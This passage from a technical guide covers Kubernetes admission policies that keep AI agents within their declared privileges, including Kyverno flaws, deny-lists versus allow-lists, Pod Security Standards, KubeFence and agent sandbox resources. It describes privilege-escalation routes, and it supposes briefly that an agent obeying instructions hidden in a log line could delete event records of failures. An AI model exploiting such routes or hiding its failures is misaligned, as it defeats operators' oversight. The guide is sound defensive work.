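      variables.declaration.permissions.exists(p, g in p.apiGroups
      && x in p.resources && v in p.verbs)))))
    message: the role has a permission that the agent's owner did not declare
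```

The two variables fetch the role and the declaration, and the validation is the subset test from the native policy on roles. Kyverno's service account needs permission to `get` both types. Without it, the lookup fails and Kyverno refuses the binding.

With this policy in place, the role's name no longer matters, so Dana can create a role called `log-reader` and bind it to the agent as long as its rules fit the declaration. The native policy on bindings would no longer have to require `read-logs`. It should still reject ClusterRoleBindings, ClusterRoles and bindings in other namespaces, because the external policy's match condition skips them.

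Neither engine's rule runs when someone edits a role that the agent already has, so the native policy on roles is still needed. An engine can also extend that policy beyond a single named role. When someone changes a role, the engine can list the bindings that refer to it, find the agents in them, and compare the new rules with each agent's declaration.

### Calculating an agent's full access

If every role an agent receives stays within its declared set D, the roles combined also stay within D. Checking one binding at a time is therefore enough to ensure G ⊆ D, provided that every binding was checked. Bindings created before the policy were not checked.

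An engine can find the permissions RBAC grants an agent when someone submits the agent's pod. It lists all RoleBindings and ClusterRoleBindings, selects those that include the pod's service account or one of its groups, fetches each role, and records where each permission applies. These permissions are the RBAC part of G, the agent's granted privileges. Unlike the native `authorizer` query, this method covers every permission in every namespace, including those granted through `system:authenticated`. It would also find the permissions Kubernetes grants the agent's groups by default, so every declaration would have to include them.

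Reachable privilege takes more work to check, because if an agent may create pods, the engine has to look up the permissions of every other service account in the namespace, such as `deployer`. It then has to repeat the search wherever one of those accounts can create pods too. CEL has no recursion, so a Kyverno policy can repeat the search only as many times as its author has written out. Rego doesn't allow recursive rules either, but its built-in function `graph.reachable` follows a chain of any length.

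Such a policy would be slow on a large cluster and hard to test, so for most agents it is more practical to refuse known escalation permissions unless the owner has also declared their consequences.

### When the engine doesn't answer

The API server waits 10 seconds for a webhook to respond by default, and the operator can set this limit anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds. If the webhook doesn't respond in time, or the connection fails immediately because the engine is down, the API server follows the webhook's `failurePolicy`. It refuses the request under `Fail` and continues as if the webhook had allowed it under `Ignore`.

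If every copy of the engine has crashed when Dana submits a binding with an undeclared permission, she gets an error under `Fail`, as does anyone who submits a correct binding. Under `Ignore`, the API server stores her binding unless another check rejects it, and the agent keeps the permission after the engine recovers. Gatekeeper's standard installation uses `Ignore` for its constraints, so an operator who relies on it to compare granted privileges with declared ones should change it to `Fail`.

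An outage under `Fail` doesn't stop agents that are already running. But if the webhook covers pods and a machine fails during the outage, Kubernetes can't replace the pods on it, including those unrelated to agents. The engine's own pods could be among them, so the webhook has to exempt whatever the engine needs to restart.

Requesters may also be able to cause a timeout. Nirmata's *v1.18* (2026), the release notes for the commercial edition of Kyverno, describes a flaw in wildcard matching that let a crafted policy or object stall evaluation. An attacker could use such a flaw to block other people's requests under `Fail`, or might get a forbidden object admitted under `Ignore` by making the engine time out before it can refuse the object.

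GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kyverno/Kyverno package* lists a flaw that let anyone who could create a policy repeatedly crash one of Kyverno's controllers. The flaw also made the admission controller drop connections, which blocked all matching requests until someone deleted the policy. It affected only the older policy types.

`Fail` is the right setting for rules about an agent's privileges, and an operator can reduce the disruption it causes during an outage by sending the engine fewer requests. Roles and bindings change rarely, so a webhook limited to them delays little when the engine is down. Pod rules that need no lookup, such as those on host access, can stay in native policies, which keep working without the engine. Running several copies of the engine also helps. Kyverno's documentation advises against webhooks that match everything and warns that including updates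 can increase requests tenfold or more.

An engine can also respond on time but skip a rule because of an internal error. GitLab's collection includes a 2025 Kyverno flaw in which the engine failed to handle an error while looking up a namespace's labels. Rules that selected namespaces by label might then not run, and Kyverno could admit objects that those rules should have blocked. No `failurePolicy` setting helps in this case, because the API server receives a normal response.

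### When the engine's copy is out of date

Gatekeeper's copy of the cluster lags slightly behind the original, and Gatekeeper doesn't wait for the copy to catch up before it answers a request. A policy decision may therefore be based on objects that have since changed. Positive Technologies' *PT-2021-23990* (2021) describes this flaw, CVE-2021-43979, which affects versions 3.7.0 and earlier. The entry rates the severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10, and lists no fixed version. Gatekeeper's maintainers dispute that this is a vulnerability, because the state of a Kubernetes cluster is only eventually consistent, meaning that copies of the data come to agree after a while but may differ at any given moment.

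In the triage agent's case, someone could add `create` on `pods` to the `read-logs` role and submit a new binding to that role a moment later. If Gatekeeper's copy still contained the old version of the role, Gatekeeper would admit the binding.

Kyverno's `resource.Get` queries the API server when the policy runs, which shortens the delay but can't remove the problem, because two related requests can be in admission at the same time. Suppose one request adds a permission to a role not yet bound to any agent, while another binds that role to the triage agent. The check on the role finds no agent bound to it, and the check on the binding reads the role's old rules. Both requests pass, and the agent ends up with an undeclared permission. Kubernetes can't lock both objects while the engine evaluates the requests.

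The maintainers are therefore right that the cause lies in Kubernetes more than in Gatekeeper. But an operator can avoid some of these races with rules that don't depend on a lookup. The native policy on roles applies to `read-logs` by name, whether or not anyone has bound it, so it refuses the extra permission regardless of timing. If Dana may choose other role names, the operator could apply the same rule to every Role in `support`, a namespace reserved for this agent.

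Gatekeeper's audit and Kyverno's background scans can also check stored objects and report violations that got past admission, including bindings that existed before the policy. They don't remove the permissions, so someone has to read the reports and act on them.

Kyverno also offers cached lookups, which reduce the load on the API server but bring back the longer delay. Kyverno (2024) introduced a GlobalContextEntry object that can store the result of an API call and refresh it at intervals (ten seconds in its example). It warned that the data could be stale. For roles and declarations, a fresh lookup is worth the extra request.

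### How policy authors could use the engine's access

The engine makes its lookups under its own service account, so the API server checks the engine's permissions instead of the policy author's. If the engine doesn't limit what authors can look up, it becomes a confused deputy.

This risk is small when only cluster administrators write policies, because they already have broad access. Gatekeeper's templates and constraints belong to the whole cluster. Kyverno, a project hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), also has policy types that belong to a namespace. CNCF's *Announcing Kyverno Release 1.16* (2025) recommends the newer ones as a way for teams to enforce their own rules without central changes. Someone with rights in only one namespace can therefore write instructions for a program with access to many.

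The first major flaw of 2026, CVE-2026-22039, arose because Kyverno didn't check that API calls in a namespaced policy stayed within that policy's namespace. Kyverno made these calls with its own permissions. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026), policy authors could read ConfigMaps in other namespaces, and Secrets too if Kyverno had access to them. They could also write objects, including policies for the entire cluster.

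*Kyverno Security Advisory* (Bugwadia, 2026) explains that a default Kyverno installation lets anyone with the built-in `admin` role in a namespace write policies there. The default installation doesn't let Kyverno read Secrets, but operators often add such permissions. Nirmata, the company that created Kyverno, had no evidence of attacks when it published the advisory in January.

The fix covered API calls but not ConfigMap lookups, which had the same flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-41068* (2026) records this second flaw as the result of an incomplete fix for the first.

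The January fix was also faulty. Arad Cohen, a security researcher at Akamai, describes the flaw, GHSA-pcx2-xcq4-65vf. After the fix, Kyverno extracted a namespace from the address of each API call and checked it before making the call. But the check handled the address as a file path, while the software that sent the request handled it as a web address. The same address could refer to a different object in each case, so a request could pass the check and still go outside the namespace. In a test cluster, Cohen gave a user access to only one namespace and used the flaw to read a ConfigMap in `kube-system`, the namespace for Kubernetes' core components.

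Akamai found vulnerable Kyverno installations in 4% of the enterprise networks it monitors. The figure doesn't measure how many of these installations let people without cluster-wide rights write policies, so the share at risk may be smaller.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-54523, involved creating objects instead of reading them. According to Sharma (2026), in *Critical Kyverno Vulnerability*, a policy that changes objects in one namespace could also make Kyverno create objects in any other. Sharma warns that a tenant could use this to create a RoleBinding that gives them `cluster-admin` rights. Kubernetes' escalation check should still apply to Kyverno's account, so this would work only if the account had every `cluster-admin` permission or the `bind` verb. The check doesn't cover other objects, such as NetworkPolicies.

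The table lists what an attacker needed in each case and which version fixes the flaw. Severity is on the ten-point scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

| Flaw | Permission needed | Severity | Affected versions | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22039 | Create a namespaced Policy | 9.9 | Before 1.15.3, and 1.16 releases before 1.16.3 | 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 | GitLab |
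| CVE-2026-41068 | Administer a namespace | 7.7 | Before 1.17.2 | 1.17.2 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-54523 | Create a NamespacedMutatingPolicy | 9.6 | 1.18.0 and 1.18.1 | 1.18.2 | Sharma |
| GHSA-pcx2-xcq4-65vf | Create a namespaced Policy | 10.0 | Releases with the faulty check, before 1.19.2 | 1.19.2 | Cohen |

Releases from before the January fix don't have the faulty check, but they are no safer, because they have no check at all. Anyone who lets namespace users write policies needs at least version 1.19.2 of the open-source edition. Nirmata has added the fix to its commercial 1.18 line. It rates the flaw as high severity, though it rates a closely related one as critical.

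The CEL policy types have had flaws too, so moving to them isn't a remedy in itself. Nirmata's notes also list a critical flaw in the CEL lookup functions, which checked the namespace and the object's name but not its type. A crafted type could redirect the request to another namespace. Another flaw let a namespaced policy read everything in a GlobalContextEntry, including data from namespaces that the policy's author couldn't access.

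So many failures of the same boundary within a year suggest that operators shouldn't rely on it, even in a fully patched version. An agent that can write Kyverno policies in its own namespace may be able to reach whatever Kyverno can, so the gate should count Kyverno's permissions as part of that agent's reachable privilege.

### Limiting policy authors, permissions and messages

The most effective precaution is to let only the platform team write policies. Sharma recommends treating permission to create a NamespacedMutatingPolicy as close to `cluster-admin`, and the other flaws justify the same caution for every namespaced policy type. In Kyverno's Helm installation, the setting `rbac.roles.aggregate.admin=false` stops the built-in `admin` role from including policy rights, as Bugwadia shows. An operator can then check whether Dana still has them from another role:

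```
kubectl auth can-i create policies.kyverno.io \
  --namespace support --as dana
```

Each of the newer types needs its own query. This restriction removes the convenience that namespaced policies were meant to provide, but it does not weaken the comparison between granted and declared privilege, because the people whose requests that comparison checks shouldn't be writing it.

Policy exceptions, which exempt chosen objects from a rule, need the same restriction. Kyverno can convert its policies into native ones, and Nirmata's notes describe a flaw in which the converted policy applied exceptions that Kyverno would have rejected.

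Narrowing the engine's own permissions limits the damage when a restriction on authors fails. The lookups for this comparison need very little:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["roles", "clusterroles", "rolebindings", "clusterrolebindings"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["agents.example.com"]
  resources: ["agentdeclarations"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

Nothing here includes Secrets or allows the engine to write. Gatekeeper's standard installation, by contrast, can read every type of object. Oleyarsh (2026), in *CVE-2026-22039*, gives a command that lists what Kyverno's admission controller may do:

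```
kubectl auth can-i --list \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:kyverno:kyverno-admission-controller
```

Operators cannot make this account harmless, because Kyverno has to maintain its own webhooks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41323* (2026) describes a flaw in which Kyverno attached the account's token to requests it sent to outside servers. Since the account can change webhook configurations, a stolen token could let an attacker control the whole cluster. The engine should therefore have its own namespace, where neither developers nor agents can create pods or tokens.

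Authors can also limit what a requester controls in a lookup. The Kyverno policy above fixes the type and the namespace, so Dana can choose only the name of a role. Some policies build the address of an outside service from fields in the submitted object, so a requester who can't write policies may still be able to redirect the call. Kyverno (2026) made this harder in version 1.18 by blocking the addresses of cloud metadata services by default. It also turned off web requests from namespaced policies unless an administrator enables them.

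A denial message shouldn't contain anything the engine has fetched. Cohen's test recovered the ConfigMap's contents from Kyverno's denial message, and GitLab's advisories describe the same leak with data from internal services. The messages in both policies above are therefore fixed text. Dana can't learn from them which permission was in excess, and she may not be allowed to read the role herself, but the platform team can compare the role with the declaration and tell her which permission to remove.

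## Deny-lists, allow-lists and what each admits

The Gatekeeper and Kyverno policies refuse any permission that the agent's owner did not declare. Many ready-made policies instead refuse only the roles, permissions or settings considered dangerous.

A deny-list admits everything except the items on it, while an allow-list admits only the items on it. They therefore differ on items that nobody anticipated. Suppose a team installs an extension that adds a new type of object to the cluster, and a role for the triage agent includes write access to that type. Policies written before the extension was installed don't mention the new type, so a deny-list admits the role, while an allow-list refuses it until someone adds the new permission.

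### Four bindings for the triage agent

Suppose a deployment pipeline submits four RoleBindings in `support`. Each gives `triage-agent` one of these roles:

- `cluster-admin`, the built-in ClusterRole for administrators.
- `support-tools`, a ClusterRole that someone made by copying the rules of `cluster-admin`.
- `triage-extra`, a Role with the agent's seven declared permissions and `create` on `pods`.
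- `read-logs`, a Role with only the seven declared permissions.

| Role in the binding | Deny-list of role names | Deny-list of dangerous permissions | Allow-list from the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cluster-admin` | Refused: the name is listed | Refused: its wildcards include listed permissions | Refused: the declaration has no wildcards |
| `support-tools` | Admitted: the name isn't listed | Refused: its wildcards include listed permissions | Refused: the declaration has no wildcards |
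| `triage-extra` | Admitted: the name isn't listed | Refused: `create` on `pods` is listed | Refused: `create` on `pods` is undeclared |
| `read-logs` | Admitted: the name isn't listed | Admitted: it has no listed permission | Admitted: all seven permissions are declared |

The table assumes that no other policy applies and that the pipeline has `cluster-admin` rights, so the escalation check refuses nothing. The two right-hand columns also assume that a policy engine looks up each role's current rules. With ClusterRoleBindings, the first two roles would give control of the entire cluster instead of one namespace, as Tenable's *5.1.1 Ensure that the cluster-admin role is only used where required* explains for `cluster-admin`. The table's results would stay the same as long as the policies cover both kinds of binding.

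Kyverno's published policy *Restrict Binding to Cluster-Admin* is a deny-list with one role name, `cluster-admin`. It stops people from binding that role for convenience, but it checks only the name, so a copy of the role called `support-tools` would pass. Adding `support-tools` to the list would help only until someone made a copy under another name.

The results for dangerous permissions depend partly on what the list contains. The table assumes that it includes `create` on `pods`, which Kubernetes counts as an escalation risk. Ready-made policies can be much narrower. One from Kyverno targets ClusterRoles that let their holders approve certificate signing requests, which Kyverno equates with granting cluster administrator rights. Used on its own, that policy would admit `triage-extra`.

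The results also depend on how the policy handles wildcards. The rules of `cluster-admin` contain `*` where other roles list their verbs, so a policy that checked only for the word `create` would admit the broadest role in the cluster. The earlier comparisons with the declaration could safely treat an asterisk as ordinary text, but a deny-list can't, because it admits anything it doesn't recognize. Google Cloud's *Constraint template library*, a collection of rules for its managed version of Gatekeeper, has a rule that refuses roles with a wildcard for resources unless an operator exempts them. The rule doesn't cover wildcards for subresources, such as `*/status`.

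The allow-list column assumes that the declaration is correct and that the policy compares the role's rules, not just its name.

The two right-hand columns agree in every row, but only because the deny-list happens to include the one permission that `triage-extra` adds. If the role added `update` on Deployments instead, the deny-list would catch it only if someone had thought to include it. *Container Escape to Shadow Admin*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that this permission may look harmless but can be enough to take over a cluster, because its holder can change the service account that a Deployment's pods use. At the time, two system programs in every cluster on GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, had this permission by default. Google Cloud's library includes a rule that blocks such changes.

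A permission can also exceed the declaration without being an escalation risk. Permission to `delete` `events` would not let the triage agent read Secrets or gain other permissions, so a deny-list of dangerous permissions would probably omit it. But if the agent followed instructions hidden in a log line, it could delete records of the failures it is supposed to report. Only the allow-list would block this permission, because that list is specific to this agent's job.

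### The Pod Security Standards

Kubernetes also provides ready-made lists for a pod's own fields. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels:

- Privileged has no restrictions. It is meant for system software that trusted users manage.
- Baseline blocks known ways of gaining extra privileges but still admits a pod with default settings.
- Restricted includes everything in Baseline and adds current good practice for hardening pods, at some cost in compatibility. It is meant for security-critical software and less trusted users.

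Operators label each namespace with a level, and an admission controller built into the API server applies it. According to Kubernetes' *Security*, the `enforce` mode rejects pods that break a rule, while `warn` and `audit` only report them. A namespace can use a different level for each mode, so an operator can enforce Baseline while finding out which pods would fail Restricted. `enforce` checks only pods, but `warn` and `audit` also check Deployments and other objects that create pods.

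A pod that leaves a field out passes rules that forbid certain values for it but fails rules that require a value. The table shows the main rules of both kinds. Seccomp, which appears in two of them, is a Linux feature that limits the requests a program can make to the operating system.

| Rule | Level | Pod without the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Don't share the host's network, process list or interprocess communication | Baseline | Admitted |
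| Don't run privileged containers | Baseline | Admitted |
| Don't mount host directories | Baseline | Admitted |
| Don't add capabilities outside a list of 13 | Baseline | Admitted |
| Don't turn seccomp off explicitly | Baseline | Admitted |
| Don't set the user ID to 0, which means root | Restricted | Admitted |
| Use only eight types of volume | Restricted | Admitted |
| Set `allowPrivilegeEscalation` to `false` | Restricted | Refused |
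| Set `runAsNonRoot` to `true` | Restricted | Refused |
| Choose an accepted seccomp profile | Restricted | Refused |
| Drop all capabilities | Restricted | Refused |

The triage agent's pod in the first example has none of these settings, so it passes Baseline but fails the last four rules of Restricted. Dana can fix this by adding the following to the container:

```yaml
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
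      runAsNonRoot: true
      seccompProfile:
        type: RuntimeDefault
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
```

Kubernetes (2021) described Restricted as protection against both known and unknown escalations. Rules that require a setting can partly do this. For instance, dropping all capabilities removes powers from the container whether or not anyone has found a way to abuse them.

Each rule allows only certain values for a field, but a field that no rule mentions can have any value, so the standards as a whole work like a deny-list of fields. Kubernetes' *Mapping PodSecurityPolicies to Pod Security Standards*, a guide for users of an older feature, marks such settings "No opinion". The standards can therefore miss a risk until someone adds a rule. In version 1.34, Baseline gained a rule against specifying a host in a container's health checks, which earlier versions had allowed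 even under Restricted. A namespace label can tie the standards to a particular version so that an upgrade doesn't cause new refusals, but the namespace then misses any rules added later. Restricted's rule on volume types handles new types more safely, because it refuses them until Kubernetes adds them to the list.

None of the three levels limits what a pod may do through the API. The standards have no rule about `serviceAccountName`, roles or bindings, and Restricted permits volumes containing Secrets and service account tokens. A pod can meet every rule in Restricted and still run under an account with `cluster-admin` rights.

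Kubernetes also has no level between Privileged and Baseline because, according to its documentation, privileges beyond Baseline are usually specific to one application and need case-by-case decisions. An agent that needed only the host's network would have to run in a Privileged namespace, which would also allow privileged containers. An operator could then add a policy that permits only the host access in the agent's declaration.

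### How KubeFence builds a list for each workload

Writing an allow-list for every field by hand would take a long time because Kubernetes objects have thousands of fields. *KubeFence* presents a system that derives the list from a workload's Helm chart, the package used to install it. A chart contains templates for Kubernetes objects and a file of default values. The fixed parts of the templates show what the workload always needs, and the values file shows what its users can change.

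KubeFence builds the list in four steps:

1. It replaces most default values with their types, such as `int` for a number of copies. If comments in the values file list the valid options, it records those instead. It also fixes some security settings at safe values, such as `runAsNonRoot: true`, and adds them if the chart leaves them out.
2. It prepares several versions of the values so that each option appears at least once. A chart for MLflow, a machine-learning tool, has a setting with two options, so two versions are enough. KubeFence doesn't try every combination, because a chart with many options would have too many.
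3. It uses Helm to turn each version into Kubernetes objects.
4. It merges the results into one schema, which lists the permitted fields and values for each type of object.

KubeFence applies the schema in a proxy between clients and the API server. The proxy refuses a request if it contains a field that isn't in the schema or a value that the schema doesn't allow. The API server accepts connections only from the proxy, so clients can't bypass it. The proxy checks requests before admission control, but a policy engine could in principle apply the same schema during admission.

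The idea depends on most workloads not needing the features that attackers exploit. To test this, the researchers linked 49 known Kubernetes vulnerabilities to the source files changed to fix them. They then ran 6,580 of Kubernetes' own tests and recorded which code each test used. Only 29 tests ran any of the vulnerable code, and those covered three of the vulnerabilities. Most of the tests were storage tests, but when these were excluded, 21 of the remaining 960 tests ran vulnerable code. This supports the idea, although tests written by Kubernetes developers may not resemble real workloads.

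#### Results for five operators

The researchers tested KubeFence on five operators, which manage Nginx, MLflow, PostgreSQL, RabbitMQ and SonarQube. They counted 4,882 fields that clients can set through the API and calculated how many of them RBAC and KubeFence could block without affecting each operator. They also measured the API server's response time during installation.

| Operator | Fields RBAC could block | Fields KubeFence could block | Response time with RBAC | Time added by KubeFence |
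|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 76.75% | 97.32% | 168.4 ms | 42.0 ms |
| MLflow | 79.54% | 98.85% | 211.0 ms | 26.6 ms |
| PostgreSQL | 59.52% | 96.50% | 178.1 ms | 35.5 ms |
| RabbitMQ | 75.30% | 96.44% | 242.9 ms | 64.7 ms |
| SonarQube | 20.73% | 97.75% | 385.9 ms | 84.6 ms |

On average, KubeFence could block an additional 35% of all fields compared with RBAC. RBAC can block a field only by blocking the entire object type, so it does worst with SonarQube, which uses many types. Even KubeFence leaves between 56 and 174 fields open for each operator.

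In the main test, the researchers wrote 15 malicious specifications. Eight used fields linked to known vulnerabilities, and seven used unsafe settings such as running a container as root. They inserted each one into legitimate objects from all five operators, for 75 cases. For comparison, they gave each operator a narrow RBAC role generated from a log of its normal activity. KubeFence blocked all 75 cases, and RBAC blocked none.

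RBAC was bound to score zero because it can't examine fields, so the Pod Security Standards would have been a more informative comparison. Judging by the fields involved, the Restricted standard would refuse 8 of the 15 specifications, including those with privileged containers or access to the host's network. It has no rule against the other seven, which include misuse of the `subPath` feature and a container with no resource limits. A list made for each workload still seems to give considerably more protection than the standards, but the gap is smaller than the published comparison suggests.

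#### Overhead and limits

KubeFence increased response times by about 50 milliseconds on average, or roughly 21%. The researchers repeated each measurement ten times, and for MLflow the increase was smaller than the usual variation between runs. The proxy used about 86 MiB of memory and raised processor use by 1.21%. It doesn't slow down programs that are already running, because it handles only requests to the API server. The test cluster had two virtual machines, so these figures may not apply to a busy cluster.

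The KubeFence paper acknowledges several limits. KubeFence currently needs a Helm chart, and it may refuse unusual but legitimate requests. It can't block a vulnerable feature that the workload uses. It accepts whatever the chart contains, so it doesn't protect against a careless or malicious chart. The paper reports that KubeFence didn't disrupt legitimate activity, but gives no rate of false refusals for users who customize their charts heavily.

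KubeFence's most serious limit for an agent is that it trusts the chart, which describes what the software's developers request, not what the agent's owner declared. If the triage agent's chart contained a Role with `create` on `pods`, the schema would presumably allow it. Free-text values are another problem. If the chart lets users set the service account's name, the schema may accept any name, including `deployer`. The schema is best used as a first draft of the declaration, which an approver then narrows.

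### How loose matching weakens an allow-list

An allow-list can admit items it was meant to exclude if its entries match too loosely. Aqua Security found this problem in `k8sallowedrepos`, a widely used Gatekeeper rule that limits where container images may come from. The rule accepts any image whose name begins with a listed string. If an operator leaves out the slash at the end of an entry, the entry also matches other registries or accounts whose names start with the same characters. Aqua found many such entries in practice but doesn't give a number. It also found a similar risk in Kyverno rules that added a wildcard to the end of each entry.

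For the triage agent, such a mistake could let a stranger's program run with the agent's permissions. Checking those permissions would not reveal the problem, because all seven are declared, so the gate has to verify the image too.

The simplest fix is to end every registry or account name with a slash. Aqua also added a check for missing slashes to its scanner, Trivy, and worked with Gatekeeper's security team on a replacement rule. The new rule, described in Open Policy Agent's *Allowed Images*, requires an exact match unless the entry ends in `*`, and wildcard entries still need the slash. Google Cloud's stricter image list format allows wildcards only after the registry's name, so an entry can't accidentally match a different registry.

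An exact entry avoids the problem for an agent with a single image. The entry can include the image's digest, a value calculated from its contents, because a version label such as `1.4` can later point to different software. Google Cloud's library has a rule requiring a digest.

Unit 42 found a more serious case of loose matching in GKE Autopilot, a mode in which Google manages the cluster's machines. Autopilot blocked pods with risky access to the host but made exceptions for approved workloads. In June 2021, when Unit 42 reported the problem, the only approved workloads were Datadog's monitoring agents. Autopilot recognized them by their image and start command, which didn't guarantee that a container was running Datadog's code. Anyone who could create a pod could therefore get the host access meant for those agents and take control of the machine.

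Autopilot also exempted two service accounts by name, even though the accounts might not exist. Someone who controlled the `default` namespace could have created an account with one of those names and received its exemption.

Google fixed the flaws by making its checks on approved workloads stricter, removing the exemptions for the two accounts, and updating all Autopilot clusters. Any policy with exceptions can have similar flaws. An entry for an approved workload should cover every pod field that affects which code runs, including the command's arguments, environment variables and mounted files. It should also reject any field the approver hasn't considered.

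### What each kind of list costs

A deny-list is easy to introduce. One rule against binding `cluster-admin` can protect every namespace, and its author doesn't need to know what any particular agent does. The rule rarely refuses legitimate requests, although it needs exceptions for software such as Flux. A deny-list can also protect a cluster whose agents have no declarations yet.

A deny-list needs updating mainly when the cluster changes. Installing Flux or OLM, for example, makes write access to some of their objects dangerous, so someone has to add that access to the list. If nobody does, no error appears, and the omission may go unnoticed until an agent or an attacker uses the permission.

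The upkeep of an allow-list depends on the agents, because each one needs a declaration and each change to its job may need another approval. If the triage agent has to start reading ConfigMaps, its owner must update the declaration before Dana can extend the role. If the owner forgets, admission control will refuse the change, and Dana will notice and report the refusal.

These refusals can delay urgent repairs to an agent, and they will be more frequent for a general assistant than for the triage agent, whose job is stable. For pods with powerful permissions, Unit 42 considers it "even better" to allow only expected operations than to block dangerous ones.

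### Using both lists together

An operator can apply deny-lists to the whole cluster and allow-lists to the agents, so that an agent's request has to pass both. Google Cloud's library combines them in a single rule for kernel settings, which refuses any setting that is missing from the allowed list or on the forbidden list.

The two kinds of list catch different mistakes. If a reviewer had let `create` on `pods` into the declaration, as in the earlier example, the allow-list would admit `triage-extra`, but a deny-list of dangerous permissions would still refuse it. If a role instead added `delete` on `events`, the deny-list would probably admit it, but the allow-list would refuse it.

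For pod fields, the operator can enforce Baseline in most namespaces and Restricted in those reserved for agents. The namespace `support` needs one label for this:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: support
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
```

The agent's declaration can then add limits that the standards don't include, such as which service account and Secrets the pod may use.

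Some agents will need a permission that the deny-list blocks. For example, an agent that runs short jobs may have to create pods in its own namespace. Once the owner has declared what that permission leads to, the operator can make an exception limited to that permission, service account and namespace. If the exception named only the service account, a broader binding for the same agent could also be admitted.

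## Agent resources, their controllers and agents that submit deployments

In the examples so far, Dana or her pipeline has submitted the agent's pod. Agent platforms let her submit an agent resource instead, a custom Kubernetes object that describes an agent or its sandbox. A controller, a program that watches for such objects, then creates the pods under its own service account. The request that creates each pod contains the controller's name instead of Dana's, so a policy rule that matches Dana's name no longer applies to it.

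Kubernetes' own controllers already create the pods for Deployments. Agent platforms add more steps, and some platforms start the pod before Dana submits anything.

### From a sandbox claim to a running pod

Agent Sandbox is a project of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group for application workloads. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* describes four types of object:

- A Sandbox describes one pod with a stable name and, if needed, storage that survives restarts.
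- A SandboxTemplate holds a pod description for reuse.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps sandboxes running in advance, so that users don't have to wait.
- A SandboxClaim requests one sandbox from a pool.

Suppose the platform team offers the triage agent through a pool. It submits the first two objects below, and Dana submits the third.

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
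metadata:
  name: triage-agent
  namespace: support
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      serviceAccountName: triage-agent
      automountServiceAccountToken: true
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      containers:
      - name: agent
        image: registry.example.com/triage-agent:1.4
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxWarmPool
metadata:
  name: triage-agent
  namespace: support
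spec:
  replicas: 1
  sandboxTemplateRef:
    name: triage-agent
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxClaim
metadata:
  name: dana-triage
  namespace: support
spec:
  warmPoolRef:
    name: triage-agent
```

These objects lead to the following requests, in this order:

| Request | Requester | What a policy can check |
|---|---|---|
| Create the template and the pool | Platform team | The pod description, before Kubernetes adds its defaults |
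| Create a Sandbox for the pool | Controller | The same description |
| Create the pod | Controller | The finished pod, including its token volume |
| Create the claim | Dana | The pool she chose and anything she added |

When Dana submits her claim, the controller assigns her an existing Sandbox whose pod is already running, so her request creates no pod. If the claim adds environment variables or storage, the controller can't use a waiting pod and creates a new one from the template.

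Admission control has to check the request that creates the pod against the declaration. Every route in this example includes that request, as does submitting a pod directly, and no other request contains the finished pod. The earlier pod policies still work here because they compare `serviceAccountName` with the declaration and ignore the requester.

If only some people may use an agent, the operator also needs a policy on claims, because the claim is the only request that contains both Dana's identity and the name of the pool.

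Policies on templates and Sandboxes mainly show people errors early. According to Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, anyone who directly submits a forbidden Sandbox sees the error message at once. If the controller submits the Sandbox for a claim, the message goes to the controller's log. Dana would then have an accepted claim but no sandbox or explanation. A matching policy on templates would show the error to the platform team, which can fix it.

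Exempting the controller from pod policies because it is trusted system software would be a mistake, since anyone who could create a Sandbox would benefit from the exemption.

#### Permission to create agent resources

A Sandbox's `podTemplate` field accepts a complete pod description, including the service account, volumes and host settings. Permission to create Sandboxes therefore grants nearly everything that permission to create pods does, even if RBAC denies the holder's direct requests to create pods. A deny-list that includes `create` on `pods` should also include `create` on `sandboxes` and write access to templates that a pool uses. Calculations of reachable privilege should count these permissions too.

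Permission to create claims is much narrower, because the claimant can't choose the service account. By default, a claim also can't add environment variables or storage, and Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* lets it add only labels from an approved domain. The label restriction keeps a claim from changing which network policies apply to the pod.

However, client software may need access to more than claims. Crabbox's *agent sandbox*, the documentation of a third-party client, lists `create` on `pods/exec` among the permissions the client requires. Unless RBAC restricts that permission to named pods, its holder can run commands in any pod in the namespace, including one that contains another agent's token. This is another reason to keep sandboxes with different levels of trust in separate namespaces.

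### Fields that set an agent's privileges

kagent, a CNCF project, describes more of the agent than Agent Sandbox does. Its Agent resource includes the model, the instructions and the tools, and its controller turns this into a Deployment. Its SandboxAgent resource has nearly the same fields but runs the agent through Agent Sandbox by default. The table combines the fields in Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* and kagent's *API Reference*.

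| Privilege | Agent Sandbox | kagent |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | `serviceAccountName` in the pod template | `serviceAccountName` in the agent's `deployment` settings |
| Isolation | `runtimeClassName` in the pod template | The choice of SandboxAgent, and its `platform` field |
| Tools | No field, since the image determines them | `tools`, with a list of `toolNames` for each server |
| Credentials | Volumes and environment variables | The same, plus `apiKeySecret` for the model and `headersFrom` for tools |

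The default for `automountServiceAccountToken` depends on how a Sandbox is created. The controller sets the field to `false` if the Sandbox comes from a template that omits it, but if Dana submits the same pod description directly as a Sandbox, the controller leaves the field alone and Kubernetes mounts a token by default. The triage agent needs its token, so the template above sets the field to `true`.

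In kagent, an Agent that doesn't specify a service account usually gets a new one with the agent's name. But kagent's *Helm chart configuration reference* includes a setting for a default account, which all such agents share if it is set. The Agent alone doesn't show which account applies, which is another reason for a gate to check the pod.

The `runtime` field in a kagent Agent selects a Python or Go implementation of the agent and doesn't affect isolation. An operator who requires gVisor, which puts a separate kernel layer between a container and the host, should check the pod's `runtimeClassName` instead.

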